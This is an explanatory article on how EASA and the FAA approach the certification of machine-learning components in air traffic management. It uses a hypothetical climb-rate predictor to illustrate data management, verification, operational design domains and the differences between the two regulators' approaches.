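Engineers usually draw system development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design and code, and the right side runs up through tests of each part and then of the whole system. EASA turns the V into a W because a learned component must be verified twice. The developers collect data, train the model and verify it in the training environment. They then convert it to run on the operational machine and verify it again there. The system requirements at the start and the system tests at the end stay conventional, and the hand-written software around the model follows an ordinary V in parallel. The team may also need to repeat earlier steps. For example, a poor result for one aircraft type can lead them to collect more data or narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

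Climb prediction is a good example because it is hard to do with conventional methods. Two aircraft of the same type can climb at 1,500 and 2,500 feet per minute because one is heavier or flies a different speed profile, and ground systems often have no data on either weight or speed profile. A 20,000-foot climb takes about 13 minutes at the lower rate and 8 at the higher. If both aircraft cover seven nautical miles a minute, they reach the top of the climb about 37 nautical miles apart. A controller who expects the faster climb may plan for an aircraft to pass above crossing traffic when it will actually be at the same altitude.

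Suppose a control centre wants to use a neural network to predict this rate from the flight plan, current track and weather forecast, and feed the predictions into its planning tools. The centre and its figures are hypothetical, but it has to follow EASA's steps.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

The centre starts with requirements for the *AI/ML constituent*, EASA's name for the hardware and software items that contain the model. These requirements cover safety, security, function, operation and interfaces. For example, the error might have to be below 300 feet per minute for 90% of climbs, and above 1,000 feet per minute for no more than one climb in 500. EASA also wants requirements at this stage for monitoring the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data, so the team has to decide how the component will handle unsuitable inputs before training anything.

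EASA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of the component from the operational domain (OD) of the system around it. The ODD's parameter ranges are often narrower than the OD's, because the designers restrict the component to conditions where it performs well enough. Occasionally a range is wider, to improve the model's performance near a limit of the OD.

| Parameter | System's range (OD) | Component's range (ODD) | Reason for the difference |
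| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 10,000 to 45,000 ft | 10,000 to 41,000 ft | Few recorded climbs go above 41,000 ft |
| Aircraft type | All | The 60 most common | The others have too few recorded climbs |
| Temperature compared with the standard atmosphere | −20 to +20 °C | −25 to +25 °C | The model learns from both sides of each limit |
| Age of the wind forecast | Up to 12 hours | Up to 6 hours | Errors are too large with older forecasts |

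One parameter's range can depend on another. The upper height limit, for example, should be lower for most turboprops than for jets. EASA asks experts in both the component and the surrounding system to review the parameters, their ranges and these dependencies.

The review guards against using a component in conditions it wasn't designed for, though it can do little about conditions the system doesn't measure. For example, weight strongly affects climb rate, but if the flight data don't include weight, the centre can't check any limit on it. The model then has to average over light and heavy aircraft, and the error requirement has to allow for the resulting spread.

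Some requirements emerge only during development. If the model performs badly on business jets, the team may exclude them, so the old predictor has to stay in service for those flights. EASA calls this a derived requirement and wants the team to report it to the people doing the safety assessment. Those people may have assumed that one predictor would serve all traffic, and they now need to consider what happens when two predictors give conflicting predictions for neighbouring flights.

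The centre also writes data quality requirements. These set the accuracy and resolution each type of data must have, how to label it and trace it to its origin, and how independent the datasets must be. EASA's starting point is ED-76A, a EUROCAE standard for processing aeronautical data.

### Data management

For the climb predictor, the data would come from the centre's surveillance recordings, its flight plans and a weather office's forecasts. Each example also needs a label, the correct answer, which software can calculate by dividing the height the aircraft gained by the time it took. But controllers often stop a climb at an intermediate level to keep the aircraft below other traffic. The calculated rate would then be too low, and the model would learn that this aircraft type climbs poorly on busy routes. EASA expects written labelling requirements, and here they need to include a rule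 for interrupted climbs.

Cleaning the data can also introduce errors. EASA gives the example of a trajectory with missing radar plots and suggests either deleting the row or filling the gap, generally with the mean value in the dataset. For height, the mean would badly distort the trajectory. If an aircraft is at 20,000 feet, has no plot at five seconds and is at 20,400 feet at ten seconds, it is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute. Filling the gap with a dataset mean of 24,000 feet would make it appear to climb at 48,000 feet per minute and then dive. Interpolating between the neighbouring plots avoids this. As a more general safeguard, EASA wants the applicant to check the data against the quality requirements after every transformation.

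The team then chooses the inputs, or features, that the model will use. It might convert successive positions into speed, or split a date into the week and the day of the week. EASA recommends removing features that largely duplicate one another and scaling the rest where the learning algorithm needs it. A common method is to subtract the mean $\mu$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

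$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

**Completeness and representativeness.** A complete dataset covers the whole ODD, and a representative one has the right proportions. Besides counting the flights in each hypercube of the ODD, EASA suggests testing completeness with principal component analysis, which compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that people can look for gaps and clusters in a plot. Drawing on MLEAP, a research project on ways to meet EASA's objectives, EASA says that applicants need several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert judgement.

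For representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of one quantity, such as air temperature in the training data and in last year's traffic. If $F(t)$ is the share of flights at or below temperature $t$, the test measures the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_t \big| F_{\text{training}}(t) - F_{\text{traffic}}(t) \big|$$

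With 10,000 independent flights in each sample, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 0.02. A gap of 0.15 would mean the training data come from noticeably colder or warmer conditions, perhaps because the team left out a summer. But the test checks only one quantity at a time. The training data could have the right shares of hot days and long-haul departures but almost no long-haul departures on hot days, when heavy aircraft climb worst.

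The 2020 CoDANN report offers a more general approach, which EASA repeats. The applicant builds a function that estimates the probability that a whole dataset comes from the intended distribution. It must give a high probability for datasets known to be suitable and a low one for datasets known to be unsuitable. This check needs no labels, so the climb team could try the function on recordings from another centre or season. The check is limited by which unsuitable datasets the team thinks to try.

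**Independence.** The team divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set reserved for verification. For safety-related uses, EASA explains independence to mean that the test set has "no common data point" with the other two. Taken literally, this would allow two radar plots recorded five seconds apart in the same climb to go into different sets. The climb team should instead split its data by whole days. EASA allows some overlap for components of low criticality, but this seems hard to justify when a control centre records new traffic every day.

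Every dataset must also be traceable to its source through reproducible operations. If the model later does badly on one aircraft type, engineers can then find out whether the cause was a faulty recording, a labelling rule or a cleaning step.

### Training

Before training, the applicant documents the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting values, the hardware and software, and the performance it expects on each dataset. It must also explain how the loss function relates to the performance that matters in operation. Suppose that, with identical inputs, half the flights climb at 1,500 feet per minute and half at 2,500. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict 2,000, a rate none of them flies. That may be acceptable for counting the traffic in a sector, but misleading for judging whether a climbing flight will clear another. A predicted range of rates would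 probably be more useful to the controller.

EASA also wants evidence that the model family is neither too simple nor too flexible. For squared error, the standard decomposition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

where the average is over the many training sets the team could have drawn. *Bias* is the error that remains in the average prediction of models trained on those sets, for example because a straight line can't follow a curved relationship. *Variance* measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. *Noise* comes from influences missing from the inputs, such as unknown aircraft weight, and more training examples with the same inputs won't remove it. The team can estimate the variance by training repeatedly on different parts of the data. EASA accepts a simpler model with somewhat higher bias if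 it meets the performance requirements, since it is usually easier to explain and may generalise better.

The team records the training curves and validation results. If it wants to rely on the training software as evidence, it must qualify that software, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the preferred approach as relying on the software as little as possible and concentrating on the fixed, trained model. The applicant must also confirm that the system can't learn online. Unsupervised learning is acceptable only at low assurance levels (AL5 or SWAL4 on the ground), partly because its generalisation is harder to demonstrate.

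### Verifying the trained model

The applicant now measures performance on the test set and passes the results to the safety assessment. A good average isn't enough, because the climb predictor might meet the one-in-500 limit overall and still make large errors on one in 50 freighter climbs. A controller working a night shift full of freighters would then see far more bad predictions than assumed in the safety assessment. Tests derived from the requirements can catch this if the requirements specify performance for each aircraft type.

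EASA suggests measuring the selected model's bias as the mean of its error on the training data, and its variance as the statistical variance of that error. This approach looks weak. These aren't the quantities in the decomposition above, and a model that has memorised every training example would score perfectly on both, because its error on each example is zero. Testing it on separate data would reveal this, which makes the test set's independence even more important.

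The first of EASA's two kinds of stability concerns the learning algorithm. To test it, the team replaces some training examples, adds labelling errors or changes the random starting values, then trains the model again. If ten training runs give the same overall accuracy but their predictions for one rare aircraft type differ by 800 feet per minute, the data for that type don't determine the model's behaviour, and the centre would be approving a model whose predictions for that type are fairly arbitrary.

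The other kind concerns how the finished model responds to small changes in its input, and EASA wants these tests to cover the whole ODD with realistic disturbances. For example, some transponders report height in steps of 100 feet, so each reading can be off by 50. A rate calculated from two readings ten seconds apart can then be wrong by 600 feet per minute even when the equipment works perfectly. If the model uses that rate as an input, the team has to show that its prediction doesn't change sharply with each new reading.

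Robustness tests include edge cases, out-of-distribution inputs, and inputs sought out because they are likely to cause errors. EASA considers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, promising for this work, but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the area around particular inputs. The applicant also checks the model's generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on its error on new data from the same distribution.

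If the results are poor, the team may change the data or the training settings and try again, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set. For example, a team that sees large errors on regional jets, adds training data to fix them and then tests on the same flights has partly fitted its choices to those flights. A busy control centre can record tens of thousands of new climbs in a month for a new test set, but a developer of landing cameras may have to pay for more flight tests.

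### Implementation and verification on the target machine

The model that passes these tests usually has to be changed before it can run in the control room. Engineers freeze it, remove the parts used only for training, and convert it to a format that the operational machine accepts. To make it faster, they may also store its parameters with fewer digits (*quantisation*) or delete connections that contribute little (*pruning*). EASA asks the applicant to identify each transformation and assess its effect on the model's behaviour and performance. Before the conversion, the applicant sets limits on processing time and memory use and decides how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's.

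Some of the easiest mistakes to make are in the software that prepares the inputs. The training software might scale wind using a mean and standard deviation in knots, while the operational weather feed supplies metres per second. A 40-knot wind then arrives as 20.6, which passes a range check because it is an ordinary wind value, and the predictions are wrong only on windy days. EASA therefore wants requirements for preparing data in operation as well as in development.

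The converted program is called the *inference model*, and the applicant runs the test set through it again. For the climb predictor, the team would compare the two models flight by flight, because their averages could be equal even if they differed widely on individual flights. The team would also repeat the stability and robustness tests and measure the response time under a full traffic load. The applicant then integrates the inference model into the wider system and uses conventional tests to check that the model meets the requirements the system's designers assigned to it.

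Ground systems have fewer limits on memory and power than avionics, so the climb team may not need to shrink its model much. However, control centres replace servers and update software throughout a system's life. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that after any change to the platform or its development environment, the applicant must analyse which assurance objectives to reassess. A new server with a different graphics processor could round results differently, so even a routine hardware replacement would require a comparison of outputs.

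### Independent checks of data and learning

The W ends with a review of the data and the learning process. In the first issue of its concept paper, EASA lists this "data and learning verification" as a separate step after verification of the inference model. People independent of the development team confirm that the team used the right datasets for each purpose and achieved the generalisation and robustness it promised.

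In the climb project, a reviewer might take 50 flights from the test set, trace them back to the raw recordings and recalculate their labels. The reviewer could also search for test days that appear in the training data. The developers may have missed wrong labels or shared days because the same script created all the datasets. Rerunning the script would repeat these errors, so the reviewer needs to do part of the calculation independently.

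EASA also lists configuration management and quality assurance. Configuration management records which data, code and settings produced each version of the model, which prevents a centre from testing one version and installing another. Quality assurance checks that the team followed the plan it agreed at the start, including any criteria it set before it saw the results.

### Explainability and safety risk mitigation

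EASA pairs explainability with learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition of explainability, which requires "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the system reaches its results, provided at a suitable time and level of detail. Engineers and investigators need to know how the model works, while controllers need information they can use during a shift.

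An engineer might check how the predicted climb rate changes with temperature. If the model predicts faster climbs in hotter air with everything else equal, it has probably picked up a coincidence in the data, such as lighter aircraft flying in summer. Controllers don't need that analysis. A likely range of heights at the crossing point and a warning when the forecast is too old might help them more. A controller with 15 flights on frequency also has little time to read extra information.

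Explainability also depends on recorded data. EASA wants the system to record enough for the applicant to monitor performance and assess safety continuously, and for investigators to work out what happened after an incident. For the climb predictor, a useful record would include the prediction, the model version, what the controller saw and the inputs as the model received them, since raw radar data alone wouldn't reveal the mistake with wind units.

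Safety risk mitigation applies when some evidence remains incomplete. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk when full insight into a model's internal logic may not be achievable. After planning the other work, the applicant decides whether that work sufficiently covers learning assurance and explainability or whether the system needs another layer of protection. This layer can compensate for partial coverage of those two areas, but it can't replace the safety assessment or the security analysis.

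The protection has to catch the kind of error for which evidence is missing. The centre could compare each prediction with the highest and lowest rates physically possible for the aircraft type, and return to the old predictor when a prediction falls outside that range. This check would compensate fairly well for weak evidence about absurd outputs, such as a loaded airliner climbing at 8,000 feet per minute. It would not catch a prediction of 2,500 feet per minute for an aircraft that actually climbs at 1,500, because both rates are possible. The centre therefore couldn't use the check to make up for missing evidence about ordinary accuracy.

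### What the draft specifications kept and changed

NPA 2025-07, EASA's draft specifications, keeps much of this method. Its requirements for representative data, separate datasets and records of where the data came from are data management objectives from the concept paper. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, the same scope as the concept paper.

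EASA has reorganised the ethics part. In its slides from November 2025 (EASA), the objective on environmental impact is unchanged, but over-reliance on AI moves to human factors and interaction with AI moves to explainability. This seems sensible for air traffic management, because specialists can study in a simulator whether a planner trusts the climb predictor too much, and a separate ethics questionnaire would add little.

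### ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard

EASA's objectives leave many choices open, such as which statistical test to use and how much disagreement between datasets is acceptable. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has been working on a more detailed process since 2019. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The committee wants authorities to recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance.

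*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025) is a draft standard that the committee described to the FAA in August 2025. It covers ground systems as well as aircraft, but only for supervised learning with models that don't change in service. For ground systems, it applies up to AL3 or SWAL2. An applicant first carries out the usual hazard analysis and can't use the standard if the component needs a higher level. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, so it could support only part of an application under EASA's specifications.

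These limits differ from EASA's. EASA's specifications also cover unsupervised learning and, according to 120magl's summary, extend to AL2. If both documents keep their present scope, an AL2 component for a conflict warning tool could fall within the specifications but have no industry standard to follow.

The central unit in ED-324 is the *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. It can contain several hardware and software items or be part of a single item. In the climb system, it would include the network and the code that scales the wind, while the display software would stay under ED-109A or ED-153. The mistake with wind units would therefore fall inside the part that gets the extra scrutiny.

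The committee regards a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It defines safety through performance thresholds and accepted error rates, so the climb predictor would be correct if it stayed within the one-in-500 limit, even though individual predictions would sometimes be badly wrong. The safety assessment then has to show that the centre can tolerate those errors.

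Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming for June 2026. In April, EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) gave a new target of the third quarter and reported that the committee had resolved the comments from objecting members. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists ED-324 as a draft. The supporting use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. As of early December 2026, a provider can follow the draft but can't cite a published standard.

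### HUCAN's comparison with air traffic management research

Many new tools for European controllers start in SESAR, the EU's research programme for air traffic management. *HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, compares the second issue of EASA's concept paper with SESAR's project handbook to see how much certification evidence ordinary research projects already produce. It finds considerable overlap in safety, security, human factors and operational concepts. SESAR has more mature methods for human factors, while EASA gives more specific guidance on the safety of AI.

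Learning assurance was the exception, as Lanzi and colleagues found no direct counterpart to it in the SESAR framework. Their toolbox for assessing automated systems also omits learning assurance methods, because they considered that CoDANN II, MLEAP and other recent work already covered the subject. Their comparison, which they call preliminary, doesn't include every SESAR process or every EASA objective.

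The gap matters because SESAR projects often develop an idea for years, through a series of technology readiness levels, before anyone seeks approval. A climb prediction project could show that controllers like the tool and that it reduces conflicts in simulation, even if nobody recorded where each training example came from. The centre could collect a new test set later, but it would have much more trouble reconstructing which recordings the researchers discarded or why they labelled interrupted climbs as they did. It might have to retrain the model on documented data.

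Lanzi and colleagues suggest that projects describe the ODD in the documents SESAR already requires for operations and technical specifications. For the climb predictor, this would mean agreeing on the aircraft types, heights and forecast ages while controllers and engineers were still designing the tool. The experts who reviewed the HUCAN work, including staff from EASA, generally endorsed the comparison, but developers wanted more practical instructions and a closer fit with the validation processes they already use. Lanzi and colleagues also warn against applying requirements written for supervised learning to generative AI and reinforcement learning, which they think need their own assurance methods.

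## The FAA's case for extending existing safety rules

The FAA agrees with EASA that the usual software standards do not suit neural networks. Its page *Technical Discipline* says that assuring machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But EASA wrote an AI framework first and is now fitting it into aviation's rules, while the FAA prefers to start from the existing rules and change them only where they prove inadequate. The FAA sets out this view mainly in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. An FAA advisory committee had recommended a roadmap in 2022 because companies didn't know how to get AI approved for use on aircraft.

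The FAA argues that aviation owes its safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service, so it wants AI to fit into these practices. US regulations on aircraft equipment require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, however it is built. These regulations were general enough to cover software when it first appeared on aircraft, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for frozen models too.

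However, the FAA says the existing software and complex hardware guidance under those regulations is inadequate for learned components, partly because nobody can trace a network's weights to the written requirements. Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so programmers can implement it and check their work by conventional methods. The new evidence has to show that this function meets the written requirements.

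The FAA and NASA are exploring a method called Overarching Properties to fill this gap. An applicant argues that the product has three properties, rather than completing a prescribed list of activities. For the climb predictor, *intent* would mean that the written requirements capture what controllers need, and *correctness* would mean that the predictor meets those requirements in the expected conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything the product does beyond its requirements causes no unacceptable harm.

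The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In hand-written software, a reviewer can find and delete a function that no requirement covers, but a network's unrequired behavior isn't in a separate part that can be deleted. If developers train the climb predictor only on airliners, it will still return a believable climb rate for a military jet.

### The seven principles

The FAA's roadmap sets out seven principles:

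1. **Work within the aviation ecosystem.** Use existing requirements and methods unless they prove inadequate. Treat problems between people and automation as human factors problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks.
2. **Focus on safety assurance and safety enhancements.** Wider social questions are outside the FAA's authority. Bias in the data still matters when it affects safety, as with a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others.
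3. **Avoid personification.** Treat AI as an algorithm or a computer.
4. **Differentiate between learned and learning AI.** Assure models that stay fixed in service differently from models that keep changing.
5. **Take an incremental approach.** Work out the evidence on real projects, since one type of evidence may not suit every application.
6. **Leverage the safety continuum.** Gain experience where society accepts more risk, as with experimental aircraft and small drones, or where a failure would have only minor effects.
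7. **Leverage industry consensus standards.** Help industry to write standards and use them where they are suitable.

The FAA bases the third principle on responsibility. When automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, and calling the system a colleague obscures this. The label also misleads users about how the system fails. A tired controller may hesitate or ask for repeats, and another controller may notice, but a conflict-resolution tool could handle 10,000 encounters well and then propose a turn into other traffic with no sign of difficulty.

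The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) goes further and advises against the words "teaming" and "assistant", while EASA calls its Level 2 "human–AI teaming". The two agencies disagree partly about vocabulary, but they also classify systems differently. The FAA classifies aircraft automation one task at a time, based on whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot has to supervise it, and whether the pilot could perform the task instead.

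The safety continuum is harder to use on the ground. A manufacturer can try a neural network in an experimental aircraft over empty land, but a control centre has no sector without airliners where it could do the same. The nearest equivalent is probably to run a new predictor on live data without showing its output to controllers. A centre could also start with low-consequence uses, such as hourly traffic counts.

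The FAA has one precedent, the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X, whose risk models it describes as developed through machine learning. The precedent is weaker than that description suggests, because the designers computed the system's logic by optimising against an inspectable probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, rather than fitting a neural network to recorded examples.

### Why a frozen model is easier to assure than a changing one

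The FAA calls a frozen model *learned AI* and a model that continues to adapt as it operates *learning AI*. It avoids the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because people might think online learning requires an internet connection.

Suppose a control centre tests a learned arrival predictor on 20,000 flights. If the model is frozen, the control room uses the same function $f_\theta$ that the centre tested, and the results remain evidence about it as long as the traffic resembles the test traffic. If a prediction goes badly wrong, engineers can reproduce the error from the recorded inputs.

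Now suppose the predictor adjusts its parameters after every landing. A simple rule would be

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),\, y_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the latest flight, $y_t$ is the time it actually took, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the rule moves the parameters the other way. Each step is small, but the steps add up, and the original test describes only the starting model $f_{\theta_0}$. An airport with 250,000 arrivals a year would get a new model about every two minutes. The FAA concludes that it is impossible to qualify each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself.

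Updates can also make a model worse. If a runway closes for three weeks, the predictor may learn to predict long delays and continue to do so after the runway reopens. It could also learn a false relationship from a faulty wind feed and retain it after technicians repair the feed. If controllers use the predictions to sequence arrivals, the landing times depend partly on the model's output, and the model then learns from those times.

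For learning AI, the developer would need to show that the model still meets its requirements after any plausible sequence of updates. This is feasible if the learning is narrow enough. For example, the centre could freeze the network and let the system learn only a correction $c_t$ of at most 60 seconds. Then

$$\big|f_\theta(x) + c_t - y\big| \;\le\; \big|f_\theta(x) - y\big| + 60 \text{ s}$$

What the system learns can add no more than a minute to the frozen model's error, so the centre can check once whether it can tolerate that. But this limit also means the system can't learn much. A network that updates all its weights has no such simple limit.

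The FAA suggests that learning AI may need new regulations, with active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. It gives this work low priority and in 2024 expected it to stay in early research for more than three years.

A learned predictor may get worse when an airport opens a new runway, even if the model's parameters stay fixed. The FAA expects developers to plan for the range of conditions over the product's whole life and to deal with conditions outside that range through normal in-service safety monitoring. Developers may retrain the model on recorded data, but each new version needs its own assurance. If assurance takes three months, the predictor can't keep up with monthly changes in airline schedules.

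Faster updates would need an agreed way to check only what has changed. On an industry panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation described "a sweet spot between static and self-learning systems" and said regulators and industry still had to define how such updates would work.

### How far the roadmap reaches

The roadmap is mainly about aircraft. Its stated purpose is to assure AI "in aircraft and related systems for inflight operations". *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), a briefing by the agency's chief scientific adviser on AI, gives the roadmap's application domain as onboard software.

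The FAA's roadmap mentions air traffic management as an area where AI could improve safety, but it excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, which leaves out most tools for forecasting congestion or managing arrivals. A learned conflict warning tool has a safety purpose, but the roadmap's procedures would not fit it either, because they rely on *issue papers*, in which the FAA and an applicant for an aircraft or equipment approval settle how the applicant will deal with an unusual feature. The roadmap's principles could apply just as well to ground systems, but it has no procedure for applying them.

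The FAA planned a separate AI strategy for its wider work, including its role as an air navigation service provider. Pham lists the strategy's goals as innovation, workforce development, adoption and support, and governance and trustworthy AI. These are organisational goals, so an engineer couldn't test a trajectory predictor against them.

### The research plan for ground systems

The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* is the document that deals directly with ground systems. Section 741 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 required the agency to consult NASA and write a plan for certifying new technologies in the National Airspace System (US airspace and its facilities and services). The version on the FAA's website is undated and unsigned, but its latest references are from 2021, so it probably predates the roadmap by several years.

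The FAA found gaps in its own procedures as well as problems with traceability, testing and training data in the software standards. It had designed its validation, verification, test and evaluation processes for traditional software and expected to expand them. It found no complete AI certification process elsewhere to adopt, although EASA, the US Food and Drug Administration and others had begun work. One possible addition to the approval process was a checkpoint, such as an assessment of whether AI is suitable for the task.

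The research has three steps:

1. Study other organisations' methods, choose use cases, identify gaps and draft an AI Certification Framework.
2. Try the framework on those use cases and on current FAA and NASA research projects, then revise it.
3. Plan its gradual adoption and identify the policies, regulations and standards that need to change.

The FAA wanted the framework to cover any software that supports air traffic management, whether the agency develops it, buys it nearly finished, modifies a bought product or reuses software it has already certified. Bought products could be the hardest case. If a vendor won't disclose which radio recordings it used to train a speech recogniser, the FAA can't rule out that its own test recordings were among them, so it would need to make new recordings to test it.

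The plan also aims to approve new technologies "with minimal additional effort", but closing the gaps it lists would take a lot of extra work. The FAA does not seem to have published a finished framework since then, so learned components enter service through the same process as the agency's other ground systems.

### How an air traffic system enters service

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization has a safety management system, whose current rules are in the *ATO SMS Manual* (2026). The organization's safety office reviews the manual every year. The central procedure, *safety risk management*, has five phases: describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it.

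European providers take much the same steps when they assess a change. For a learned arrival predictor, one hazard might be that it predicts too early an arrival, leading a controller to leave too small a gap for the aircraft. If the risk were too high, the team could show the old prediction next to the new one.

New systems also go through a series of investment decisions, and the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2022) sets out safety work for each. Before the agency can begin a formal investment analysis, the programme needs a safety plan, an operational safety assessment and an initial treatment of development assurance. The usual software standard for development assurance is DO-278A. Starting this work early helps with machine learning because the team can still arrange to record the data it will need.

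The last hurdle is the *in-service decision*, which authorises deployment. An archived FAA page from 2016, *In-Service Decision*, lists the criteria at that time:

- a demonstration at a key test site and satisfactory operational test reports;
- an approved safety risk management document;
- a security authorisation;
- a completed readiness checklist;
- agreement among stakeholders that the system is ready.

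Test results from a key site are weaker evidence of performance at other sites for a learned component than for ordinary software. Hand-written code applies the same rules in Denver as in New York, and engineers can read them to see what might differ. Good results from a learned predictor in Denver show only that it suits Denver's mix of aircraft, winds and routes. The FAA could require test results from each site before the predictor goes live there, but the criteria on the 2016 page do not include this requirement.

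Some programmes also need an independent operational assessment before deployment. Under the FAA's *Acquisition Management Policy* (2016), the Air Traffic Organization's chief operating officer, acting through its head of safety, selects these programmes based on factors such as complexity, operational criticality, cost and safety risk. Machine learning isn't one of the factors named, although using it could make a system count as complex.

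The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service supervises all this from outside the Air Traffic Organization, but both belong to the FAA, so outsiders may see little of the evidence. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after the FAA had extended its advisory tool SMART to the whole country, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no substantive information proving that the tool had been validated.

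The federal government's rules on its own use of AI add a second set of obligations. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated 26 August, binds the department's agencies, including the FAA, when their staff use AI, and applies throughout an AI system's life. It seems to cover tools that FAA controllers or flow managers use. However, it is a department-wide policy and does not replace a safety case for a particular control room.

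### EASA and the FAA compared

| | EASA | FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A general AI framework, which EASA then fits into each domain's rules | Existing rules, with changes where they prove inadequate |
| How it sorts systems | By AI level (1A to 3B) and assurance level | By criticality and, for aircraft, by how far each task is automated |
| Preferred evidence | Learning assurance, covering the data, the training process and the model | Measured characteristics of the finished model |
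| Models that learn in service | Outside the first proposal | A separate, low-priority research problem |
| Initial limit on risk | No systems whose failure could be catastrophic | Low-criticality functions first |
| Ground systems | Within the general framework, with detailed guidance still to come | A research plan and the normal acquisition process |
| First approvals | Special conditions for individual projects | Issue papers for individual projects |

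The agencies are closer than labels such as "new rules" and "existing rules" suggest. EASA has given up its plan for a binding "Part-AI", and both handle their first aircraft projects case by case. Their clearest technical disagreement is about evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft industry standard ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on what they finally deploy. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics:

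- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data;
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain (ODD);
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

An advantage of measuring the finished model is that it tests what controllers will use. It also works better for a bought product with a poorly documented history. But errors in the data can make the measurements misleading. The climb predictor could score well on precision and expected error even if its training and test data shared the same labelling mistake, which EASA's independent data review is meant to catch. The FAA's list includes data completeness but not correct labels, so a provider would be wise to collect both kinds of evidence.

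The FAA and EASA both want to avoid making manufacturers repeat approval work. Pham says EASA's earlier work helped inform the FAA roadmap and names mutual acceptance of design approvals as a goal. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend a common standard, joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU aviation safety agreement. They work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, so they have a direct interest in having one approval accepted everywhere.

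Ground systems would gain less from mutual acceptance, because the FAA issues no product certificate for them that EASA could recognise. A common standard could still help a supplier reuse its test results and data records in both the US and Europe. EASA will recognise ED-324 only if the standard continues to cover ground systems as well as aircraft.

The United Kingdom's approach is closer to the FAA's. The government's 2023 white paper on AI proposed no general AI law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) based its own approach to AI on those principles in 2024. The UK also kept the EU's 2017 rules for air navigation service providers in law after Brexit, so NATS still has to make a safety argument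 for a change such as a learned runway monitor. The UK principles also cover fairness and redress, which the FAA's do not, but they are no more specific about how much test data is enough.

### The complaint about missing criteria

Critics of the FAA's approach say that it leaves developers unsure which methods are acceptable. The agency concedes in its own roadmap that this uncertainty is a barrier to getting products to market. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA talk at an FAA meeting, Neogi (2024) listed uneconomic development costs, slow adoption and unknown risks as consequences of having no suitable assurance method.

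In the best-known FAA project to use the case-by-case method, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm that recommends cruising levels to pilots with a small neural network. The pilot makes the decision, and the tool has the second-lowest of the five airborne assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA an account of the network, its ODD, training data, training process and test results. The two sides then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an issue paper. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel covered by Evans that this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA, although the function was not new.

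That is a lot of effort for a low-risk tool, and an issue paper resolves the question only for the project it covers. The FAA planned to generalise from several such papers in "certification position papers", targeted for early 2026, but gave no date for the advisory circulars that would set out common methods. Congress is considering a bill that would push the agency in this direction for aircraft in general. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would require a published plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Nehls, 2026) calls for stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address.

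Some of the pressure for AI-specific rules also comes from American research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. The recommendation is consistent with the FAA's principles, which allow new methods where the old ones fail, but it suggests that modest additions to the existing standards won't be enough for safety-critical functions.

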